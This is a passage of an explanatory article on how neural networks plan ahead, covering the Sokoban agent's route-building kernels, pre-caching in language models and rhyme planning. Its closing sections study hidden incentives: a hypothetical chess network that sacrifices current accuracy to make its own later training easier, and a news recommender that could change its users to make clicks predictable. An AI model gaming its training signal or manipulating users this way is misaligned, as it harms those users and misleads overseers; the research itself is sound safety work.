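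Those weights also show how a plan for the boxes becomes an action. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it. One kernel copies values from a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted one square up. This supports Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the agent plans the boxes' routes before its own. The agent channels also build a path from the agent to the box. Four next-action channels then pick out the planned move on the agent's square, and four others spread it over the whole board for the output layer to use. Changing these channels redirected the agent at least 98.9% of the time, but they are so close to the output that this is little evidence of planning.

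### Growing a route from both ends

The network updates its channels by convolution. The new value on each square depends on the values in the 3 × 3 block around it, and the weights are the same everywhere on the board. A kernel is the set of nine weights that connects one channel to another. If the kernel from the right channel to itself has a large positive weight for the square on the left and weights near zero elsewhere, a strong value on one square produces a strong value on the next square to the right. Repeated updates extend this into a line of right pushes across the board. Taufeeque and colleagues call kernels that do this plan-extension kernels.

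The whole procedure has six parts, which run at the same time in the real network:

1. The encoder, which reads the board, marks squares near the boxes and targets. In the right channel, it marks squares at and to the right of a box, where a route of right pushes would begin. It also marks squares to the left of a target, where the last right push would begin.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these marks into paths. Forward kernels extend a path from a box in the direction of the push, and backward kernels extend a path from a target in the opposite direction. Turn kernels pass a value from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.
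3. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values, which stop a path from growing past them.
4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative value spreads back along the path and erases it.
5. If several directions are active on one square, they inhibit each other until only the strongest remains. This is the winner-takes-all step. It applies only to short-term channels, so it doesn't delete plans for later.
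6. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and boxes and deletes the completed step from the plan.

Each convolution can extend a path by only one square, but the network can add several squares in one step because it has several channels for each direction, spread over its three layers. On a 20 × 20 board, the paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. This helps explain why the agent needs more thinking steps in longer corridors.

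A network with fewer layers should need more game steps to build a plan. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) used probes for the agent's planned path to compare related Sokoban networks with one to eight layers, and the results fit this expectation. The shallower network planned less within each step but seemed to make up for it by continuing to plan over the next few, and it solved nearly as many levels.

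The clearest pictures of the plan-extension kernels are averages over many kernels. Many individual kernels show the expected pattern, but most are shifted or include an extra square or two. This pattern therefore describes the network's combined behaviour better than it describes each kernel.

A ConvLSTM also has a separate memory, the cell state, which can keep information without passing it through the kernels. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step reduced the solve rate by 21.3%. Doing the same to the hidden state, which the kernels read, left the network unable to solve any level. The network therefore keeps its plan mainly by passing it repeatedly through the kernels.

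### Two equally short routes

The following example shows how the network might choose between two routes. The numbers and rules are invented and much simpler than the real ones. A box stands on square a, the target is on h, and there is a wall in the middle:

| a (box) | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| **d** | **wall** | **e** |
| **f** | **g** | **h (target)** |

Open floor surrounds these nine squares, so the agent can reach every side of the box. Two routes take four pushes each. The upper route goes right, right, down, down, and the lower route goes down, down, right, right.

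At tick 1, the encoder marks the two possible first pushes, both on a, with 0.6 for right and 0.5 for down. It also marks the two possible last pushes, down from e and right from g, with 0.5 each. At tick 2, forward extension copies the values from a to b and d, while backward extension copies the values from e to c and from g to f. Both routes now connect the box to the target.

From tick 3, the two directions on square a compete. Each direction's new value is twice its own old value minus the other's old value, limited to the range 0 to 1. Each of the remaining squares takes the value that the previous square on its route had one tick earlier.

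| Planned push | Tick 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper route: a, right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| b, right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c, down | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| e, down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower route: a, down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
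| d, down | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f, right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| g, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

At tick 3, the value for moving right on square a is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the value for moving down is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The gap between them triples each tick, from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.9. By tick 5, the plan to push down from square a is gone, and the rest of the lower route disappears one square at a time. The real agent would run eight ticks in less than three moves.

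Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. The network's activations for the two routes were about equally strong at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero, the activations for both routes persisted. The network therefore uses these kernels to choose between the routes, at least in this level.

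### Erasing a blocked route

Suppose e is also a wall. The down channel would get a negative value on e, and the backward kernel would pass it to c. A turn kernel would pass it to b in the right channel, and from there it would reach a. The plan to push right from a, which started out stronger, would then lose to the plan to push down. The kernels that extend positive values also spread negative ones, so the network doesn't need a separate mechanism to erase the route.

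Taufeeque and colleagues observed this pruning in a 20 × 20 level. A path grew backward from the target until it reached a junction, where it could go straight on or turn. It first continued straight, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative value at this second wall spread back towards the junction and weakened the straight option, so the path grew along the other branch and joined the path from the box. When they forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

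They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which a planned push lost more than half its value in one step, just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure may be because short-term channels also receive negative values from the winner-takes-all step and from rules of thumb for avoiding dead ends.

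Because of how the researchers selected these cases, the percentages don't measure how often the agent abandons a bad plan. But they are better evidence than Bush and colleagues' examples that the agent evaluates its plans, since they show that the network drops a route because part of it is impossible, which is a fact about where the route leads.

The Sokoban research grew out of a simpler case. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that learned from examples to mark the path between two points in a maze. In plots of its output, positive values seem to spread from the start and goal, and negative values from dead ends, until only the path remains. The mazes had no loops, so only one path connected any two points, and removing the dead ends was enough to find it. In Sokoban, several routes may work, so the network also needs a way to choose among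 them.

### Part of a transition model

A transition model predicts the next state of the environment after an action. The forward kernel for right pushes encodes one such prediction, that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. The backward kernel encodes the reverse, that a box can reach a square by being pushed right from the square to its left. Because the network applies the same weights at every square, these predictions also apply in unfamiliar levels. The negative values at walls encode that some pushes are impossible.

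The model-free agent learned these rules because they helped it earn reward. The chess work raised the question of whether a network relies on stored patterns or general routines. In Sokoban, the plan-extension kernels are clearly a general routine for composing moves, because they build a long route by repeating the same short extension.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as "part of a learned transition model". The kernels mainly encode how a box or the agent changes position. A complete model would also predict where a push leaves the agent and which later pushes it rules out.

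### Larger boards

If the network builds long routes by repeated extension, it should be able to plan on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a zigzag level that can be made any size. The network solved the level on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on all larger ones.

The network fails because the path's values fade as the path gets longer. In a 40 × 40 level, the plan couldn't grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. If, hypothetically, each extension kept 90% of the previous value, only about 4% (0.9^30) would remain after 30 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108% and stop the fading, while the network's nonlinear functions would keep the values from growing without limit.

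When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag level on boards up to 25 × 25. It also solved the 40 × 40 version of the level with the blocked path. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that the network failed at 1.4 because the plan got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack. A path that reinforces itself this strongly is probably hard to erase.

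This experiment supports the explanation that long plans fade, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the plan-extension kernels. The researchers scaled all the kernels that carry the hidden state, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. They also had to replace the output layer, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, with a small probe that predicts the original network's action with 77.9% accuracy.

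### Why the agent usually takes the shorter route

The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network tends to pick the route that connects first, rather than keeping track of the total penalty for each route and picking the one with the lowest. The first route to connect is usually the shorter one, since paths grow at about one square per convolution.

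They tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They drew most of both routes into the network's starting memory, leaving two squares to fill in on each, and the network chose the longer route. Both routes connected, but the longer one had higher values when it connected, which the researchers attribute to the straight-extension kernels. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. A network that compared stored route lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times.

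This result comes from only one level, with a starting memory that would be unlikely to occur in normal play. But it suggests that the agent might sometimes choose a long route with few turns over a shorter one with many, because turn kernels are weaker than straight ones.

The step penalty may still have shaped this mechanism during training. Picking the route that connects first usually saves steps, so training could favour it without the network representing a route's total penalty. The network does estimate its total future reward, and the researchers think it does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. That estimate would reflect the length of the plan, but the network does not seem to use it to choose between routes.

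### How this differs from tree search

A textbook search program keeps the states it has reached separate from each other and decides which one to explore next. A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, picks the state with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. The Sokoban network has rough counterparts to the parts of a search program, but they work differently:

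| | A* | MCTS in AlphaZero | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | States and the distance to each | A tree of positions with average scores | A map of planned moves for each direction |
| What it extends next | The state with the lowest estimated total distance | The branch that best combines a high score, a high policy probability and few visits | Many paths at once |
| How it chooses | By the length of the complete path | By visits, which depend on scores and policy probabilities | By the strongest direction on each square |

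The network works from both ends, as do the bidirectional searches that programmers write. Its larger difference from a tree search is that it represents all its possible routes on the same maps, where they compete on shared squares and nothing separates one complete plan from another. A search tree can hold two complete alternatives and record the whole board after each move.

The network also has no clear equivalent of the score that a search program gives each line. An earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argued that the path values serve this purpose, since they spread along a route and help decide which route survives. The researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, more cautiously describe the mechanism as "sort of a value function". The caution seems right, because the two-route test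 suggests that a strong value can reflect how a path grew instead of how much reward it would bring. The network does compare routes, which is a limited form of search, but it does not seem to calculate the outcome of each complete plan and pick the best.

### Unexplained parts

The detailed analysis covers a single network, but the researchers also examined four others that they had trained independently. They found plan-extension kernels in all four and the winner-takes-all mechanism in most, so these structures are not an accident of one training run. Other designs may plan differently. *Looped Actor* (2026) presents an agent that applies the same layers repeatedly and solves substantially more levels than DRC(3,3) with fewer weights. The evidence from DRC networks doesn't show whether this agent uses anything like path channels.

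Finding the algorithm took a lot of manual work. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried several common techniques, including automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, but these did not work well. AI agents have since attempted part of the same task. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network but no web access, and asked whether the network plans. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper, but they did not discover that the network plans from both ends. They were better at finding information about future moves inside the network than at explaining how the network uses it.

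The 21 unlabelled channels, for which the researchers couldn't identify a clear meaning, may also contain part of the plan. Facts about the current board predict these channels' values with an average correlation of only 0.16, but adding the agent's later moves raises the correlation to 0.40.

Some of the agent's behaviour also remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers describe how the network finds a route for each box, but not what determines when it switches between boxes. Small, apparently irrelevant changes, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which route the network chooses. Winner-takes-all competition can turn a small difference into a firm choice, but the researchers have not traced the source of these differences.

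## Language models: preparing for later words under a next-word loss

A language model trained to predict the next word also has a one-step target, but its training can reward preparation for later words in a way that Leela's cannot, because Leela handles each board separately. During training, a language model processes a whole passage at once, and attention lets each position use activations from earlier positions. If the model predicts the tenth word badly, gradient descent can also change what it computes at the third word.

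Let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. All positions share the same weights, but suppose for a moment that each position i had its own copy, θ_i. The gradient for the shared weights is then the sum

Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i.

With three predictions, this sum has six terms. The three terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction. The other three change the computation at one position to reduce the loss at a later one. The Sokoban agents receive a similar signal through their memory.

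The training text is fixed, so the model's prediction at one position never affects which words follow. Losses at later positions can reward the model for storing useful information, but not for choosing a word that makes the rest of the text easier to write.

### Blocking the gradients from later words

A language model's activations at one word often help to predict words further on. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for this. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next word. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, knowing that a story is about a dog helps to predict the next word and many of the words after it.

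To separate the two, they developed myopic training, which removes every term with j > i from the sum above. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training no longer adjusts them to reduce later losses. The model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training does not reward pre-caching. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

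They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct answer is x_n. If it is on, the answer is

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10)).

A two-layer model can compute sin(10x_n) in its first layer at position n, before the value is needed. When the switch comes on, the second layer can then add up the ten stored values. Without this preparation, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines at once.

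The ordinary models learned to prepare. At p = 0.3, their loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Even at p = 0.01, where a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being used, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

Preparation matters much less in natural text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Preparing for later words also seems to make the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. When another model used the ordinary model's earlier activations and learned only to predict the next word, its loss was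 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

The gap is larger in arithmetic. The same design learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits, each padded with zeros to a fixed length. Padding to ten digits instead of five raised the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers to 99%, but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. The extra zeros give a model more positions in which to compute, but a myopic model gains nothing by using them, because predicting another zero is easy.

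Wu and colleagues also gave models from the Pythia family further training of both kinds and found that the gap in loss grew with model size, from 70 million weights up to 2.8 billion, the largest they tested. These models had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from losing pre-cached features they already had. This makes the comparison less clean than the one for GPT-2, which started from random weights.

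### Features that the next word does not need

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) added a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at positions where it doesn't help, even under myopic training.

The researchers tested all three explanations on a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Such a model represents the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They split every training step into the part due to the immediate prediction, the part due to later predictions that use the same activations (pre-caching), and the part due to shared weights (circuit sharing). For squares irrelevant to the next move, the immediate prediction made no detectable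 contribution. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and circuit sharing probably contributed more. Finding a representation of something that matters only later therefore doesn't by itself show that training rewarded the model for preparing it.

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times as large as GPT-2's. The models, texts and methods differ. In Wu and colleagues' version of myopic training, later losses still train the weights that extract information from earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, so their myopic training removed more than the incentive to prepare.

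Their test on a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, favours the breadcrumbs explanation. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on predicting the next word with the effect on predicting later words. They also trained a linear map to predict words up to five positions further on. The features that mainly affected later words contributed less to this map than those that mainly affected the next word. Much of the information about later words that can be read from the model on ordinary text therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the next word. But the result is an average over many features, so it doesn't rule out preparation for later words in tasks that need it.

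### Finding a path backward from the goal

In path-finding, the right first step depends on where the path ends. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar encoded mainly the next few tokens, while models trained to find long paths also encoded much more distant ones.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small transformer finds paths through trees. The model has six layers and 1.2 million weights. Its input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and it has to output the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

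Suppose the path is A → B → C → G, where G is the goal. The first layer stores each node's parent with that node and copies G to the position where the model will make its prediction. The second layer looks up G's parent, C, and adds it there. The third layer adds B, and the fourth adds A. The model can then predict B as the step after A. With six layers, it can follow five connections back from G this way.

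To check this account, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. Performance stayed close to normal for paths of up to five connections. The experiments on Leela have not established this kind of step-by-step calculation.

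For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes and later joins the partial paths. It does this at positions, such as commas, that carry no information of their own. Altering the activations at these positions had little effect on paths within the five-step limit but a large effect on longer ones. A partial path is of little use for predicting the next item in a shuffled list, so this looks like pre-caching, although Brinkmann and colleagues did not block gradients to test it. When neither method reaches far enough, the model falls back on a rule of thumb, favouring children of the current node that have children themselves.

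### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse provides a natural-language test of lookahead. A model could write a line word by word and look back for the rhyme only at the end, which would require memory but no lookahead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that its researchers had expected something like this.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began writing a line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's multilayer perceptrons with 30 million simpler features and traced which of them led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

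The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose different words in the middle of the line, leading up to "habit" instead. A possible later word affected an earlier one, much as a possible 3rd move affects Leela's choice of its 1st.

In another test, they suppressed both planned words and added a feature for "green". This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

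These additions show that the model can write towards a word it represents in advance, but not how often it does so without them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planned words in the others, or the model may not always plan. They also chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and say it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

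### Measurements across model sizes

Later studies measured how common such planning is, with conflicting results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to produce that word (forward planning) and must also shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). Only backward planning involves choosing a current word in light of a future one.

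In the researchers' simplest test, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The largest model's activations contained features for the planned noun, and setting those features to zero made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights had such features too. When the researchers multiplied them by five in cases these models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely.

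On couplets, the same models showed forward planning but no strong backward planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Steering it at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme made it produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers then removed the last word from the original and steered versions of the second line and had the still-steered model fill it in. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the steered line did not prepare for that rhyme any better than the original. The model seems to retrieve the rhyme only near the end of the line, although some features prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

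Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered the activations at a single token at the end of the first line, using the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering.

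Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by giving the model only the second line, without its last word, and having it complete the line without steering. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines that had been written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to their original rhyme. In a separate question-answering test, steering towards a different noun changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is present in models with at least 1 billion weights.

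Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word. The steering could produce the new rhyme whatever the line said, and so hide a difference between the two lines. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but their test can succeed even if only the last few words prepare for the rhyme. For example, a line ending in "sun and" makes "rain" likely however the line began. In the one model whose rhyme mechanism they examined closely, the attention heads that carry the plan usually affected word choice towards the end of the line. Both studies are therefore better evidence that models prepare for a rhyme over a few words than that they plan a whole line.

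In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether other models store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude does. Probes could decode the coming rhyme there in the largest model from each of three families. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme, at a single position across all layers, and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

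| Model (billions of weights) | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32) | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only the largest Gemma used the information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The other models kept using the last word directly, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. The figures come from only five pairs of first lines, but the small sample can't explain such a large difference between the models.

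This negative result concerns where a model stores the rhyme. A model that looks back at the last word of the first line could still choose the middle words of the second line to suit the rhyme, and Ma and Rui did not test those words. Size alone doesn't make a model store the rhyme at the line break, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't do so.

None of the rhyme studies blocked gradients during training, so they don't show that pre-caching produced the plans. People who write couplets lead up to their rhymes, so guessing "rabbit" also helps a model predict "like", and the loss on "like" alone could train the model to make that guess. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan because the recorded text supplies the correct "an" even when the model fails to predict it. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning on text the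 model writes itself, where it has to continue from any badly chosen word.

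## What the findings show about learned horizons

Leela's policy loss scores one move at a time and a language model's loss scores one word at a time, yet both kinds of network can compute further ahead. Whether they also act for the sake of distant outcomes is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing three measures. The training horizon is how far ahead the loss or reward counts consequences. Computation depth is how many future moves the network considers within one decision. The objective horizon is how far ahead an outcome can be and still lead the system to give up score on the current step to reach it.

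### Three horizons in three systems

| | Leela's T82 network | Sokoban agent, DRC(3,3) | Language model trained on next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | Known: one move for the policy loss, the end of the game for the value loss | Known: the rest of the level, with a reward losing half its value about every 23 steps | Known: one word per prediction, though errors on later words also train earlier computation |
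| Computation depth | Measured on selected puzzles: good evidence for the 3rd move, fairly good for the 5th, tentative for the 7th | Measured with probes: box pushes up to 50 steps ahead | Measured in some models: usually a few words, sometimes to the end of a line of verse |
| Objective horizon | Unknown | Measured on corridor levels: later rewards in the same level. Beyond the level: unknown | Unknown |

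The objective horizon is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because "score" means whatever the training signal measures. When Leela sacrifices a knight on g6 to prepare mate on h4, its policy loss doesn't measure the lost material, only how well the network's probabilities match the search's visits. The search also favours the sacrifice, so Leela gives up no score by playing it. Similarly, a language model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming has predicted the next word well, so it gives up no score either.

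When the Sokoban agent has enough time to compute in the corridor levels, it passes up an immediate reward of 1 for the nearest target so that it can finish the level later. It also walks in circles before its first push, losing 0.1 points per step. Training on discounted future reward favours both behaviours.

Even so, an agent's behaviour can make its objective horizon look shorter than it is. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), from the AI safety organisation FAR AI, describes levels that the agent solves only with six extra thinking steps. With those steps, the agent took much longer to place the first three boxes, but the time for the fourth barely changed. The post calls the agent "greedy by default", but the same weights produced both the greedy and the patient behaviour, so the agent may take an early reward only because it hasn't yet found the better plan. A fair test of its objective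 horizon has to give it enough time to compute.

### The inference from one-step training

The chess results invite a short argument:

1. Leela's policy network learned from one-step targets.
2. It computes several moves ahead.
3. Therefore, short-sighted training does not produce short-sighted systems.

The first premise is true of the loss but not of the labels, which come from a search through later moves. Training the value head may also have contributed to the lookahead. Repeating the 3rd-move experiments on a network without a value output, such as the behavioural-cloning network of Ruoss and colleagues, would show whether the policy target alone is enough to produce lookahead. The second premise holds for the puzzles researchers selected, and probably for a smaller share of ordinary positions.

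Whether the conclusion is right depends on what "short-sighted" means. If it means that a system's computation ignores the future, the conclusion is right about Leela, apart from the doubt about the value head, because the network learned to compute later moves even though its loss scored only the current one. The conclusion doesn't follow if "short-sighted" means that a system won't give up present score for later gain. That would also require that a network which computes later outcomes acts for their sake, and none of the lookahead experiments supports this.

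T82's training positions and labels came from the games and searches of an earlier model, so computing ahead could help T82 only by improving its prediction of the current label. Its situation was much like that of someone who earns a fee for every newspaper chess problem she solves. She calculates several moves ahead because the right first move depends on what follows. But she has no reason to give a wrong answer today to get an easier problem tomorrow, and her answer couldn't affect tomorrow's problem anyway, because the newspaper chooses it.

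Lookahead still matters for the objective horizon, because a system can't reliably give up score now for a later gain unless it can predict that gain. A network that represents later moves already has part of what this requires. A network trained on a one-step loss may therefore be able to take distant consequences into account, and further training on a longer-term reward might put that ability to a new use.

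The Sokoban results can't fill this gap in the argument because that agent learned from long-run reward. Its planning shows that a network can learn to plan without a built-in model of the game, but not what short-term reward would produce. Researchers could test this by training the same design with several discount factors, including zero, and applying the same probes to each agent. If the routes the probes could read became shorter as the discount factor fell, computation depth in Sokoban would depend on the training horizon. In chess, computation depth can exceed the horizon of the policy loss because the labels themselves depend on the future.

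### Two chess networks

Two hypothetical chess networks that look ahead equally well can illustrate the difference between computing ahead and acting for later gain. The matching network predicts, as accurately as it can, the share of visits the search gives each move. The simplifying network also favours moves that lead to positions where the search's choices will be easier to predict later in the game.

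Suppose the search gives 80% of its visits to an attack and 20% to a queen trade. The matching network predicts those shares and has a loss of about 0.50, the lowest possible. The simplifying network reverses them, which raises its loss to about 1.33. Now suppose a program samples its move from the network's probabilities, and trading queens leads to simpler positions that lower the loss by 0.1 on each of the next 20 moves. The simplifying network trades queens 60 percentage points more often, so its total loss on those 20 moves is lower by 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 on average. Its loss is 0.83 higher on the current move, but about 0.37 lower over the whole game.

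In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, both networks could choose the same move for the same reason, and patching h4 would reduce its probability in both. The lookahead experiments therefore can't tell them apart. Knowing how a network learned is more informative:

| Training set-up | Do the network's choices affect later positions? | Can later losses influence earlier choices? | Network it favours |
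|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions and labels, as for T82 | No | No | Matching |
| Games guided by the current network, with a separate loss for each position | Yes | Not through the gradient | Matching, unless some other process selects for easy games |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards a low total loss over each game | Yes | Yes | Simplifying |
| Repeated selection of the networks with the lowest average loss on their own games | Yes | Yes, by deciding which networks survive | Simplifying |

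Selection can favour the simplifying network without a change to the loss. If developers train 20 networks and keep the one with the lowest average loss on its own games, they may partly be selecting for easy games. Selecting the network that wins the most matches would avoid this, because simplifying instead of playing good moves would usually lose games.

A behavioural test could use positions where the search's preferred move leads to difficult positions and a slightly worse move leads to easy ones. The simplifying network should overrate the worse move. However, T82's late layers already favour safe play, and safe moves may well lead to calmer positions that are easier to predict. A matching network that had learned to be cautious could make the same mistakes.

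A better test would change what follows the move. Researchers could continue training each network in its original set-up, adding random noise to the labels in positions after a queen trade but leaving the labels for the decision to trade unchanged. The matching network should keep giving the trade about the same probability, while the simplifying network should learn to avoid it, because trades would no longer lead to easy positions. Adding equal noise to unrelated positions would control for general damage to the network.

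### Direct tests of short-sighted reward

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran experiments on a similar problem. Their main example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

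An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. When a chess network guides its own training games but learns from each position separately, the incentive to simplify is present but should stay hidden.

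One of their tests uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but costs 1 on the next, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a short-sighted agent should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates is giving up present score for later gain, which is what the objective horizon measures.

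Another test applies the same idea to prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so its best guess is zero for both. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number becomes exactly zero on the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 instead of zero raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now but makes the next step easier.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests, almost never acting on the long-term incentive. Adding population-based training, which trains many agents at once, changed this. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of agents with copies of agents from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward for each choice still excluded its later effects, yet with large populations and short intervals the agents often learned to cooperate.

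Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. Selection may compare learners over more than one step. It may also pick up a correlation between cooperation and reward, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and so tends to receive a better reward.

Further experiments on each explanation showed that either can be enough to produce cooperation. To test the longer period, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that maximised the total reward over a set number of steps. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one step.

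One experiment tested the correlation using Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, with a discount of zero and no outer process. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. When it switches to defecting, its first defection earns 0.5, but each one after that earns −0.5, so defecting soon looks no better than cooperating. The runs where it learned to cooperate all started with a stored bad result from defecting and the previous choice set to "cooperate". Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

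These results show that objective horizon and computation depth are distinct. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments with ordinary and population-based training, the policy was a single adjustable number that set the probability of defecting. It could not represent a future move, yet selection could make it behave as if later rewards mattered. By contrast, Leela computes later moves, but nobody has shown that it gives up any score for them.

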